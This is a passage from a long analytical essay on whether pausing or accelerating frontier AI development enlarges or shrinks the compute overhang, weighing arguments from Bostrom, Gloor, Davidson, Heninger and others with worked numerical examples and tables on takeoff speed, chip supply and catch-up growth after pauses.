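Hurrying early in order to pause later works only if developers actually pause. If competition makes the pause impossible, hurrying has only used up time. Bostrom likes the idea of a leading developer using its lead to take extra precautions, since this needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. But he notes that it is unclear who is ahead and that any lead amounts to a few months. A government moratorium could last longer, but with a greater risk of lasting too long.

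The case for early speed in Bostrom's paper rests on the death rate and on faster safety research once AGI exists, and overhang plays almost no part in it. Overhang appears in a list of ways a pause could go wrong. The usual warning is that AI capabilities could leap when the pause ends, and Bostrom adds a more extreme case in which the pause lasts until ordinary consumer hardware can run dangerous AI and nobody can control it any more. The timing models include neither possibility, so they can't show whether the overhang from a late pause would cancel some of its benefit.

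In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence, a position he calls abhorrent under present circumstances. Bostrom's conclusions are more cautious. He writes that the analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself, and according to a preface to the forum version, he had planned a second analysis, aimed at minimising existential risk, but set it aside. In a reply under *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, he added that he would not argue that considering only existing people is correct, or that it is his own view all things considered. Leaving out future generations matters a great deal, because they would lose little from a ten-year delay but everything if superintelligence destroyed humanity.

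Davidson, who commented on a draft of Bostrom's paper, has a similar view about timing but does not want to race. He would choose an international pause in two years over one now, because AI might by then be able to help solve the problems a pause is meant to give people time to solve. He guesses that this could make the pause ten times as useful, and thinks that a pause shortly after GPT-4 would have achieved almost nothing useful. He still supports efforts to bring a pause closer, and would prefer a world about to pause today to the actual one. He calls all of this very tentative.

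Both pieces of advice depend on how much time is left. If Lifland and colleagues are right that AI could replace the best human researchers in 2027, little of the early stage is left to hurry through, and a pause that starts in two years could come too late.

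## Does speeding up use up the overhang or enlarge it?

The objection assumes that speeding AI up shrinks the overhang, just as slowing it down enlarges it. A chip that is training a model today isn't sitting unused, but the effect on the overhang depends on whether companies speed AI up by spending more on training runs, improving their methods or getting more chips made. Spending more, the kind of acceleration most people have in mind, may not shrink the overhang much, or at all.

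### Before and after spending peaks

Training runs can grow very quickly only while developers are still raising their budgets. *Why I’m in favor of immediate action in compute governance* (Gloor, 2023) calls this the ramp-up phase. In this phase, the largest runs grow both because companies pay more and because computing gets cheaper. The phase ends when the leading developer is spending as much as it is willing to. After that, runs grow only as fast as chip improvements and, to a small extent, economic growth allow.

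Suppose the largest run costs $1 billion today, no developer will ever pay more than $100 billion, a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing each year, and, for simplicity, methods stay the same. If transformative AI needs a run that would cost $10 billion at today's prices, developers can have it this year by spending ten times as much, and they could then raise their spending tenfold again. If they instead take three years to get there, the same run costs about $3 billion, and they could then raise their spending 34-fold. Hurrying shrinks the overhang in this example, but transformative AI arrives three years sooner and the remaining overhang still allows a big jump immediately afterwards.

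Now suppose transformative AI needs a run that would cost $1 trillion at today's prices, and developers can spend at most $100 billion. They can't afford the run until computing is ten times cheaper, which takes nearly six years. Transformative AI arrives on the same date whether they reach their spending limit next year or in year five. Reaching it sooner gives researchers several more years with models close to the dangerous level. By contrast, if a ban lasted the whole six years, spending would rise a hundredfold at once when it ended.

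The case for larger training runs now therefore works only if transformative AI is too expensive to arrive during ramp-up. Otherwise, Gloor says, faster progress mainly brings it sooner and makes at most a slight difference to takeoff. An opponent of limits on compute must either be confident that transformative AI won't come during ramp-up, or concede that things will probably go badly if it comes early and argue that the gains in worlds where it comes late outweigh this.

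Gloor thinks the first argument requires more confidence than anyone should have. He objects to the second because we couldn't recover from slowing down too late, but might still be fine if we slowed down too early. If transformative AI is more than a decade away, developers who evade the limits can't yet build anything that threatens humanity.

This reply leaves out the backlog, which grows during an early pause even if everyone obeys the rules. Gloor's own proposals would reduce that problem by moving the limits over time and letting an expert commission authorise larger runs.

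Gloor also discusses the idea, similar to Christiano's view, that the world would be better off if somebody had spent billions of dollars to build GPT-3 many years earlier. He sees some merit in it but thinks the present is different, because nobody knows today that the ramp-up will end before transformative AI arrives. His other reason is that researchers learned a lot from GPT-3 about which approach might lead to transformative AI, and got a useful model to experiment on. He guesses that most alignment researchers would call the jump to GPT-3 particularly significant, though they would also expect stronger models to make their work easier.

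### Exchanging one overhang for another

In a LessWrong post later in 2023, a writer who had believed that investing early might soften takeoff described building a simple model to explain why and finding the opposite. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* uses "overhang" to mean any improvement that developers have yet to make, including methods nobody has discovered. That is much broader than unused computing power, so "headroom" is a clearer word for it.

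In the model, capability is a sum of three logarithms:

capability = log(spending) + log(computing per dollar) + log(efficiency of methods)

In the model, takeoff starts when capability reaches a fixed level, equivalent to 10^36 operations. Each of the three inputs has a fixed amount of headroom, and developers use up a certain share of what remains each year. Once takeoff starts, AI does most of the research and those shares rise about a hundredfold, with adjustments for how long each kind of improvement takes. Takeoff ends when no headroom is left. The model measures danger by the peak speed of takeoff, calculated by multiplying the headroom left in each input by the rate at which developers use it, then adding the results. Methods dominate this sum because they have the most headroom and improve fastest.

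Takeoff always starts at the same capability, so the total headroom left at that point is also the same. Developers who have used more of one kind must have used less of the others. The table shows this with simpler, invented numbers, in orders of magnitude (factors of ten). There are 20 orders of headroom in total, and takeoff starts when developers have used 12 of them. During takeoff, they use up spending and chip headroom at a rate of 0.5 a year and methods headroom at a rate of 2 a year.

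| Before takeoff | Spending left | Chips left | Methods left | Initial speed of takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Spending rises faster | 1 | 2.4 | 4.6 | 10.9 |
| Methods improve more slowly | 1.5 | 1.5 | 5 | 11.5 |
| Methods improve faster | 2.4 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 8.8 |

In this case, faster spending halves the remaining room to increase spending. But takeoff then comes earlier, when chips and methods have improved less, and the extra room to improve methods more than offsets the lost room to increase spending.

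In the post's own calculation, tripling the rate at which developers use up spending headroom before takeoff raises peak takeoff speed from 25.5 to 28 orders of magnitude a year. When the model also allows for the training hardware that becomes free once a run ends, the same change raises the speed from 24 to 52.

At 52 orders of magnitude a year, AI would improve tenfold every week. Current growth in compute and methods is about 1.5 orders of magnitude a year. The author calls the figures "much more illustrative than predictive" and says the relative increase matters more than the absolute numbers. Some of the inputs are arbitrary, and the author chose others so that takeoff would start around 2040. The author spent 33 hours on the post and warns that it might be wrong in important ways. The post leaves out the main drawback of hurrying, which is that people would get less safety research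 done before takeoff.

The author ran one check, using Davidson's more detailed takeoff model. Faster growth in spending raised the peak speed in that model too, which the author found encouraging but clearly not enough to confirm the simpler model.

If the model is roughly right, a person can oppose both a spending race and a pause that mainly slows progress in methods, because each makes takeoff faster. This is one of the few ways to reject both without adding a separate belief about politics or morality. It doesn't defeat the reductio, though, because faster progress in methods makes takeoff slower, according to the last row of the table. The author accepted this and wrote that capabilities research on methods could do net good. He or she even suggested that open-source developers may reduce the danger, since most of them can't afford large runs and work on efficiency instead.

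The model's results are also more favorable to some pauses than its title suggests. Slower spending would reverse the effect in the second row, so limiting the size of training runs should make takeoff slower, provided that research on methods continues. In practice, such a limit would slow that research somewhat, because researchers need large runs to test some of their ideas. The model also doesn't include a ban that ends on a particular day, which is what Belrose feared.

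One commenter objected that the model treats the room for increased spending as fixed. The commenter argued that the relevant measure is the share of the world's AI chips used in the largest training run, and that the possible increase doubles every couple of years as chip production grows. Raising spending quickly gives it less time to grow, so on this view the model underestimates the benefits of doing so. The author found this interesting and offered to look for an easy correction. A second commenter pointed out that technical limits determine takeoff speed only if nobody controls the takeoff, and that a pause might help people gain that control.

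The three kinds of headroom also aren't fully separate. Davidson notes that many improvements in methods help more in larger runs. A developer who spends more therefore gets more out of methods that people already know, and some of the methods headroom disappears along with the spending headroom. This would weaken the effect in the second row, though nobody has worked out by how much.

### Chips that train can also run copies

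Most of the difference between 28 and 52 comes from hardware freed up when training ends. The developer then has a finished model and an idle supercomputer well suited to running it.

Suppose a model trains on 10 trillion tokens (pieces of words) in 100 days, or 100 billion tokens a day. A copy that writes 100 tokens a second produces about 8.6 million a day. If the computers used for training can process tokens at the same rate when running the model, they can run nearly 12,000 copies at once. The actual number could be higher or lower, because running a model takes less arithmetic per token than training it but usually uses the chips less efficiently.

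Using more computing to train a model increases the number of copies that can run on the training hardware afterwards. Developers who use 100 times as much computing typically train a model ten times as large on ten times as much data. If training takes the same number of days, they need a supercomputer 100 times as powerful. Each copy of the larger model needs ten times as much computing to run, so the new machine can run ten times as many copies as the old machine could run of the smaller model.

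*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* assumes that these copies do AI research and that, because they are all clones of one researcher, 100 times as many get only ten times as much done. Research speed then grows with the fourth root of spending. A developer who spends 16 times as much on training gets twice the research speed afterwards, and uses up the remaining room for better methods twice as fast.

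The author thought this effect might be greatly overestimated. Techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting and teams of agents improve results by using more computing per task, so developers can run fewer copies. The author saw this as a possible safety measure. Developers could pay a thousandfold premium to run ten very expensive AI researchers in 2029, instead of waiting until 2030 and suddenly being able to run 10,000 cheap ones.

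Bigger training runs therefore use up the overhang discussed in the pause debate, but not the one Bostrom described. They enlarge Bostrom's overhang if developers build new machines for the runs.

### Demand brings more chips

Developers who want bigger training runs buy more chips, which leads manufacturers to make more. Imagine that the world has 100 units of AI chips and the largest training run uses 10, so runs could grow tenfold. Developers double the largest run to 20, which leaves room for only a fivefold increase. But if the resulting model persuades investors to pay for another 100 units, runs can grow tenfold again. The overhang is then as large as before relative to the largest run, and the world has enough chips to run twice as many copies of the first transformative AI.

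Something like this happened after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Its success set off a huge investment boom, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, more than quadrupled its AI hardware sales in 2023. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold computing power equal to about 20 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, and the world's stock of it had tripled that year.

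Christiano estimates that some of the time lost to early spending is regained later, while getting chips early loses more time. If higher spending also leads companies to build chip factories sooner, both effects occur and may cancel out.

But this argument also weakens the case against a pause. If larger training runs lead companies to make more chips, halting those runs should lead them to make fewer. Suppose the largest run before a pause uses 10 units of chips, and the world's stock would otherwise reach 100 units by the end of the pause. If the pause discourages investors and the stock reaches only 60, the largest run can then grow sixfold instead of tenfold. Anyone who says racing fails to shrink the overhang because demand creates chips should therefore expect a pause to create less overhang than Belrose feared. Elmore made a similar point about falling orders.

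However, a pause in frontier training wouldn't remove most of the demand for chips. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most computing power had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest probably serves smaller developers, recommendation systems for social media and advertising, image and audio generation, robotics and biology. The leading companies would still need chips to run the models they already sell. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that demand for model output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it.

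Chip supply is already lagging behind demand. The hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026.

During a shortage, a company that buys more chips mostly takes them from other buyers. A sudden increase in training budgets would therefore use up existing capacity at first, as supporters of acceleration expect. High prices would then encourage manufacturers to build factories, which take years to open. If transformative AI comes in 2027, most of the extra chips will arrive too late to affect its takeoff, but if it comes in the 2030s, today's spending will have helped create a much larger stock of hardware for it to use.

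### How much room is left in 2026

Investment in AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1 per cent of the world's economic output. OpenAI alone plans to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. Spending this high might be a sign that the ramp-up is nearly over.

Epoch AI thinks the leading companies have a few more years of unusually fast growth ahead. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start at 20 per cent and quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock triples, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 per cent within five. After that, they can keep quadrupling only if world spending on AI hardware more than doubles every year. Sustaining that from a starting point near $1 trillion would require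 AI to speed up economic growth dramatically.

So the industry is probably still in Gloor's ramp-up phase, which looks likely to end around 2030. Lifland and colleagues expect AI that can replace the best human researchers well before then. If they are right, extra spending now mainly brings that AI sooner, without the benefits of racing that depend on a completed ramp-up.

That describes each company's total computing power, and individual training runs are much smaller. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 operations in training, including some that advanced the frontier. He attributed this to fast algorithmic progress. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Kaplan also thinks a developer might in future stay at the frontier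 without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in one run. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need so much of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

Such a run is small relative to Anthropic's computing power, which was probably equal to at least a million H100 chips at the end of 2025. If each chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly 40 per cent of its peak, together they could finish a run of 10^26 operations in about three days and one about 35 times as large in 100 days. About half of this computing power was on a single campus in Indiana, and Anthropic has added much more since.

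*Taboo compute overhang* defines an overhang by whether the largest training runs could quickly grow, and by that definition this looks like a big one. But the calculation is incomplete. Kaplan's figure covers most of the Claude models released in 2026, and the largest may have used more. The figure does include the later stages of training, as backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform*. A commenter there thought that the strongest public Claude models probably used more than 10^26 operations, and guessed that the run Anthropic has postponed to January 2027 will use about 1.5 × 10^27. A run of that size would use up much of the room for growth at once.

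The compute used in the final training run is also a poor measure of how much goes into a new model. Epoch AI found that final runs made up only a small share of spending on research computing at OpenAI and two Chinese developers. GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, even though Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's yearly spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Chips that run experiments are already helping to make AI more capable, so they aren't unused in the ordinary sense. Moving them to one enormous run would speed up that run but slow the search for better methods.

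Chips that answer customers' questions are a better candidate for an overhang, since a company could switch many of them to training. The takeoff model assumes that developers need about ten months to start using more spending headroom, because they first have to build a supercomputer. A company that already has the machines could start much sooner. Developers would then use up spending headroom faster during takeoff than the model assumes, and using it up beforehand would do more to slow takeoff down. But the company would have to turn away paying customers during a shortage, and whether it would do that probably depends on how close it thinks its rivals are.

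## Does progress catch up after a halt?

The overhang argument against a pause depends on catch-up growth, and so does the parallel argument for speeding up AI. Without catch-up growth, AI progress would resume at its old speed after a pause instead of leaping ahead. Speeding up now would also not slow later progress, so the world would never regain the time it lost.

Zach Stein-Perlman's *Cruxes for overhang* (AI Impacts, 2023) describes two extreme possibilities for progress after a pause. In the return model, developers go straight back to the curve that progress would have followed without the pause. In the resumption model, progress continues at its old rate from the point where it stopped. Suppose AI would become dangerous in six years without a pause. After a three-year pause, it still becomes dangerous in year six under the return model, but in year nine under the resumption model.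 The clawback, c, is therefore 1 in the return model and 0 in the resumption model.

The difference also matters to a single company considering a pause on its own. Under the return model, it can stop for a year and then jump back to where it would have been, while under the resumption model it permanently loses a year of its lead.

Stein-Perlman thinks the answer is somewhere in between, but doesn't know where. He suggests asking how good a training run the size of GPT-4's would have been in 2018. If the result would have been nearly as good as GPT-4, then developers lacked only computing power, and a sudden supply of it would have let them progress very quickly. A common estimate is that methods improved 2.83-fold a year, or about 180-fold over the five years to 2023. At that rate, the 2018 run would have performed like a 2023 run with 1/180 as much compute. This doesn't settle the question,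 because nobody knows how much of the 180-fold gain researchers would have found without building ever larger models along the way.

He gives several reasons to doubt a full return to the curve. A training run of 10^28 operations would go better if the developer had done one of 10^27 a year earlier. New models also bring in revenue, investment, staff and data about how people use them, all of which help build the next model. A pause interrupts these, and they don't restart at the level they would have reached.

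### Pauses in other technologies

In 2023, Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, looked for historical cases in which a technology improved along a clear trend, something outside the technology stopped its progress while an important input kept improving, and progress then quickly returned to the old trend. He went through several hundred graphs, mostly from a database of 135 technologies and a set of 21 case studies of possible jumps in progress. He also considered products that governments had banned and later legalised.

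The closest match was the land speed record. It rose steadily until war broke out in 1939. Nobody set a new record until 1947, and large gains only resumed in 1963. Meanwhile, engineers had developed jet engines for military aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get these engines until after 1958. A jet-powered car first broke the record in 1963, and two years of very rapid progress followed. But the record didn't quite get back to the old trend line, and then it stalled again.

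Heninger found no other case of an outside interruption followed by faster growth. Progress in optical cables and particle accelerators slowed and then surged, but for technical reasons. One generation of optical cable needed three separate changes before it worked. After Prohibition ended in 1933, Americans drank less than they had before it began, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper to make. Many other graphs showed pauses followed by similar or slower growth. He concluded that technologies don't typically develop an overhang after an outside interruption, and that people shouldn't treat one as the most likely result of an AI pause.

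He added that people don't seem to expect overhangs elsewhere. Nuclear power was getting steadily cheaper in the 1960s, before tighter safety rules helped reverse the trend. Advocates of nuclear power think looser rules might cut building costs tenfold, back to 1960s levels, but they don't predict the far larger fall that would come from extending the old trend to the present. Two commenters did see nuclear power as an overhang, because engineers have designed several generations of better reactors that hardly anyone has built. One expected growth after deregulation to be slow while the industry rebuilt its workforce and factories, and then faster.

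Another commenter proposed as an example the naval treaty that limited warship building between the world wars and lapsed in 1936. Aircraft kept improving under the treaty, and by the commenter's count the American carrier fleet grew more than eightfold during the Second World War. Heninger found a similar pattern in the total tonnage of the American navy, and perhaps the Italian, but not in those of the other great powers. He also found the data unreliable. A naval history writer pointed out that the United States would have built a great many ships in any war with Japan, treaty or not, which seems the better explanation. But the example still shows how quickly a frightened government can multiply its output, which matters if a pause ends because of a war or an arms race.

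Only a technology that somebody halted from outside while its inputs improved can test whether progress catches up, and few of the several hundred graphs in Heninger's search seem to show one. Suppose five did, and one of those five technologies caught up. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a chance from a few trials, would then put the next case's chance of catching up at (1 + 1) / (5 + 2), or about 29 per cent. With one success in 50 cases, the chance would be about 4 per cent. Heninger's search makes catch-up growth look uncommon, but it can't rule it out for AI.

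AI may also differ from most of the technologies Heninger studied. A commenter on the AI Impacts blog suggested that many technologies have no overhang because their bottleneck is research into the technology itself. For AI the bottleneck might be compute, which will keep getting cheaper whether or not governments pause frontier development. The land speed record, the one partial match, supports this objection because its main input, jet engines, improved to meet demand from other customers. Heninger answered that racing cars account for almost none of the demand for jet engines, while AI is a major market for graphics chips and the only market for some specialised ones. A pause in car racing would therefore barely affect jet engines, but a pause in AI would slow progress in chips.

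### What a halt does to chips, money and staff

The LessWrong post that separated the strong overhang claim from the weak one makes this argument about nearly every input. If governments halted large training runs, companies would have less reason to invest in better chips, chip factories, data centres and research, and fewer people would enter the field. Many of these inputs also depend on earlier ones. A company can't fill a data centre before somebody builds it, or test a design for a very large model before it has the chips. The delayed progress might therefore take nearly as long after a pause as it would have taken without one. According to the post, a leap would be more plausible if a pause held back one input while everything else continued as before.

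Heninger similarly argues that new technologies depend on enthusiasm about their future success, and that even a temporary ban convinces investors that the next big thing is elsewhere. He expects money to return fairly quickly after a ban, but thinks it would take longer to win back people who had changed careers.

The speed of the rebound matters because it determines how much time safety researchers have with strong models. The table below assumes that AI becomes dangerous after five more years of normal progress, and that the last two of those years are the valuable ones for safety research. It also assumes that governments pause all progress for five years, starting now.

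| Speed of progress after the pause | Dangerous AI arrives in | Time spent on the last stretch | The pause does net harm if the value ratio (v) is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Year 10 | 2 years | (never) |
| Twice normal | Year 7.5 | 1 year | 3.5 |
| Four times normal | Year 6.25 | 6 months | 1.8 |
| Instant return to the old curve | Year 5 | None | 1 |

If progress after the pause runs at twice the normal speed, the pause adds 3.5 years before the last stretch and removes one year from it, so it does harm only if a year near the end is worth more than 3.5 ordinary ones. In the table, a year of pause is worth as much as any other early year. Belrose would value it less, which would lower these thresholds. If the pause lasted three years instead of five, an instant return would not shorten the last stretch, because developers would begin it when they would have without a pause.

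The post's author took the chip shortage of 2023 as strong evidence against a leap after a halt, reasoning that if manufacturers were cautious about expanding during a boom, they would presumably be more cautious after losing some of their biggest customers. A commenter attributed the shortage instead to physical limits on how fast anyone can build factories, and to the fact that a near-monopolist like Nvidia profits from making fewer chips than customers want. If physical limits are the cause, a pause might hardly affect supply, since manufacturers would still sell everything they could make. Chips are scarce again in 2026, so a halt to large training runs would have to remove a lot of demand before production fell.

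Several commenters objected that a realistic pause, unlike the one in the post, would cap only the largest training runs. Most of the demand for chips would remain, and researchers and hobbyists could keep making models more efficient. One commenter doubted that fewer people would enter the field unless they expected the pause to last well over five years. Another thought that a cap on large runs would create about 90 per cent of the overhang that critics fear. Smaller companies, he or she added, could use the time to learn what the leaders know, so more of them would be ready to race when the cap ended.

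### The 32,000-fold jump

The prediction of a 32,000-fold jump after a three-year pause comes from the same exchange, and it depends on three assumptions.

The assumed 64-fold gain from chips over three years is far too high. The commenter took the fourfold gain per generation from a comparison of how well two Nvidia gaming cards run models. Those cards came out two years apart, so three such generations would take about six years, not three. The comparison also ignores price. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimates that training performance per dollar improves about 1.3-fold a year, or 2.2-fold over three years. At Epoch AI's more recent rate, the three-year gain would be 3.3-fold.

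The other two assumptions are less extreme. A 64-fold gain from methods works out to fourfold a year, which is well within the range of published estimates. Spending that doubles each year grows more slowly than the 3.5-fold annual growth that Epoch AI reports.

| Gain over three years | Commenter's estimate | Low estimate | Recent trends continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips per dollar | 64 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
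| Methods | 64 | 1.3 | 216 |
| Spending | 8 | 1 | 43 |
| All three multiplied | about 33,000 | about 3 | about 31,000 |
| Equivalent in normal years of progress | 3.2 | 0.3 | 3.2 |

The low estimate assumes that budgets stay flat and that the only improvements that continue are those that work equally well at every size. The last row uses the capability scale from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, on which frontier models have gained about 0.55 units a year.

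If every recent trend continued, the total would be almost the same as the commenter's, though for different reasons. But those trends describe progress without a pause. The commenter's multiplication therefore assumes the return model, in which chips, methods and budgets all keep to their old trends even while developers can't train the models that pay for them. The assumption about budgets looks weakest. The post's author asked whether companies' willingness to spend would really grow smoothly throughout a pause, and what would happen if the pause lasted ten years.

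The jump is still large even if only part of it happens. On the same scale, a 33,000-fold increase is worth about 1.7 units, while the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is about 1.05. Even the 1.1 units gained in the earlier $500 million example would be about as large as that gap.

### How much do methods depend on large runs?

Most of the possible jump comes from better methods, so it matters whether methods would keep improving under a cap. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that better methods would add about 0.3 units a year even if training compute stayed fixed. At that rate, capping training runs at today's largest size would slow progress by a little under half, and a three-year cap would create a possible jump of about 1.4 years of normal progress. But the plausible range is 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, so a cap might slow progress by anywhere from less than a tenth to four-fifths.

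The range is wide because the calculation depends on how much extra compute improves capability, and the researchers could measure this in only three families of models, all made by Meta. Two imply that methods improve about four- or fivefold a year, and the third implies twentyfold. Other work doesn't narrow the range much. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year. It warns that fast progress would make dangerous models trainable on small clusters that nobody monitors.

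Two recent accounts of what drives frontier models reach opposing conclusions. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It used each model's compute, release date and developer to explain its score on a test of knowledge and reasoning, and found that compute accounts for 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier. The best models' training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold in that time, while methods shared across the field improved 7.5-fold, or roughly 3.5-fold a year. Methods mattered much more for smaller models, and among the major developers the compute needed to reach a modest fixed score fell 50-fold.

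Anthropic's experience in 2026 looks very different, since Kaplan credits better methods with most of the recent growth in capabilities. Mertens and colleagues use data that end in early 2025, before most of the progress from training models to reason, and estimate compute from a model's size and the amount of text it learned from. Each account could therefore be right about its own period.

If compute drives progress at the frontier, a pause that caps large training runs holds AI back, and lifting the cap allows a large jump. If methods drive it, developers keep advancing under the cap, so the delay is shorter and the later jump is smaller. A critic can't consistently claim that a cap would barely slow AI and that ending it would cause an enormous leap, unless the methods researchers find during the cap need large runs to produce their gains.

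Some methods do work like that. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compared transformers with the older LSTM design by training small versions of both. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach one level of performance, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a better level. Extrapolating to 2023 compute budgets gives the transformer an advantage of about 350-fold. That last figure is uncertain because the largest models in these experiments had about 29 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

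Yet inventing the transformer took little compute. Barnett estimates that the experiments in the original 2017 paper took about 4 × 10^19 operations on a single machine with eight chips. He catalogued 36 innovations behind two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and found that researchers could have developed about half of them with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 (2019). *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) likewise concludes that even the strictest hardware controls would not stop language models from improving.

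Inventions that take little compute to find but help only in large runs would accumulate under a cap. But researchers may not recognise them, because they may look useless in small experiments. After the cap ends, developers would have to sort through three years of untested ideas, which takes time and chips. Barnett counts only the compute reported in the first paper on each innovation, leaving out failed attempts and later tests at full size. He also finds that the compute used to develop new innovations has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, half of the innovations in 2028 will need around 10^24 operations or more, so a cap at that level might slow research considerably.

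A cap at today's frontier would still leave researchers with a lot of compute. Davidson guesses that AI companies measure their progress in methods every few months, too short a time for growing compute to inflate the result much. If so, most of the gains they measure now would continue under such a cap.

### When AI does the research

During a cap on large runs, companies could still use their existing models as researchers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that the company has an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A November follow-up, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks without help, up from 23 per cent in March. *AI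 agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents did best at monitoring training runs but failed three-quarters of the time at writing the complex code that runs finished models. OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than the amount of code and number of experiments it produces, because research has many other bottlenecks.

According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish thinks capabilities may advance faster as AI takes over more research on methods, even if training runs hardly grow. That would let developers whose training compute is capped make more progress during a pause, and would also leave more methods to use in larger runs afterward.

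How much AI speeds up research today is disputed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that AI has sped up Anthropic's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR attributes about 80 per cent of the past year's acceleration to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half, because Anthropic would also have given its faster researchers more chips for experiments. The blogger nostalgebraist doubts both accounts. In a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a long-running thread, the blogger notes that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning training, and that Anthropic's models sped up in the same way in late 2025. Anthropic may simply have adopted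 the same kind of training on a large scale a year later.

If AI does come to do most of the research, a backlog of chips becomes more dangerous. Tadepalli uses a formula in which the speed of software progress depends on research labour L and research compute K:

speed ∝ L^0.55 × K^0.45

Suppose a pause ends with ten times as many chips available for research as when it began. If people do the research and their number hasn't changed, only K rises, and progress is about 2.8 times as fast. If AI does the research, the extra chips can also run ten times as many AI researchers, so L and K both rise and progress is ten times as fast. The takeoff model in the LessWrong post on backfire risks assumed that a hundred identical AIs get only ten times as much done as one. Under that assumption, progress is about 5.3 times as fast.

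After a pause, developers would have chips that they would otherwise have had only once their AI was far more advanced, so they could pass through the next levels of AI much faster than without a pause. This catch-up growth requires only that the chips exist and that companies can use them for research. If governments kept research compute at its old level, ten times as much AI labour would make progress about 3.5 times as fast. Tadepalli argues that his analysis supports such rules.

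The formula also applies to acceleration. If automated researchers arrive sooner, fewer chips will be available to run them, which is close to Altman's 2023 case for short timelines. Someone who opposes a pause because of this rebound therefore has the same reason to want automated research early, unless they would rather slow chip production.

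## When does overhang reasoning stop applying to a pause?

The overhang argument is strongest against a short pause in which governments cap only the largest training runs, leave chips and research alone, and then lift the cap in a single day, just as AI is becoming able to do AI research by itself. Developers can then use the whole backlog at once, and their extra chips can run AI systems that do research as well as train models. The usual thought experiment is similar. Heninger's *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* describes a worldwide five-year ban on AI progress, during which hardware keeps improving and after which governments lift the ban completely.

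Belrose saw little value in extra time with GPT-4, but a pause just short of automated research would give researchers much stronger models to study. So the overhang argument counts against even this pause only if it lasts long enough for many chips to accumulate but is too short for safety researchers to learn much from the models they have.

### If AI would have become dangerous during the pause

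The table below assumes that AI would become dangerous in five years without a pause, and that each of the last two years is worth twice as much for safety research as each earlier year. It also assumes the worst case for a pause, in which progress jumps straight back to its old curve, as in the return model described by AI Impacts.

| Length of pause, starting now | Dangerous AI arrives in | Early years gained | Late years lost | Net gain, in early years |
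|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | Year 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 years | Year 5 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 5 years | Year 5 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| 7 years | Year 7 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 10 years | Year 10 | 7 | 2 | +3 |

A two-year pause makes no difference, because AI progress returns to its original curve before the valuable years begin. The worst time to end a pause is when AI would have become dangerous without one. Each additional year of pause after that is a gain, because dangerous AI would otherwise already exist.

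If AI is only one year from being dangerous, a pause can lose us at most one late year. Any pause longer than two years then does net good, even if the time it gains is no more valuable than early time. Lifland and colleagues' forecast for 2027 is close to this case.

An opponent can reply that nobody knows when dangerous AI will arrive. If it is really five years away, a pause of between three and seven years does harm according to these figures. The table also counts only research time. After a ten-year pause, an instant return would carry AI five years past the dangerous level in one step, and anyone who thinks large jumps are dangerous in themselves should count that against the pause.

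Short timelines weaken the case for racing even more. If AI is one year from being dangerous, bringing a year of progress forward makes it dangerous immediately, so no time can be gained later.

### Stopping chips and research as well

A broader pause would leave a smaller overhang. In *We're Not Ready* (2023), Holden Karnofsky, who was then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and is married to Anthropic's president, described the pause he would choose if everyone shared his views. Under it, governments would stop all work on making general-purpose AI more capable, including the search for better methods, and all construction of the hardware most useful for large training runs.

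He worried that campaigning for this might produce only a temporary ban on large runs. The ban could end because developers found a way around it, because governments accepted inadequate safeguards, or because people decided that its supporters had raised a false alarm. Progress might then be "extraordinarily fast", and the international race more intense.

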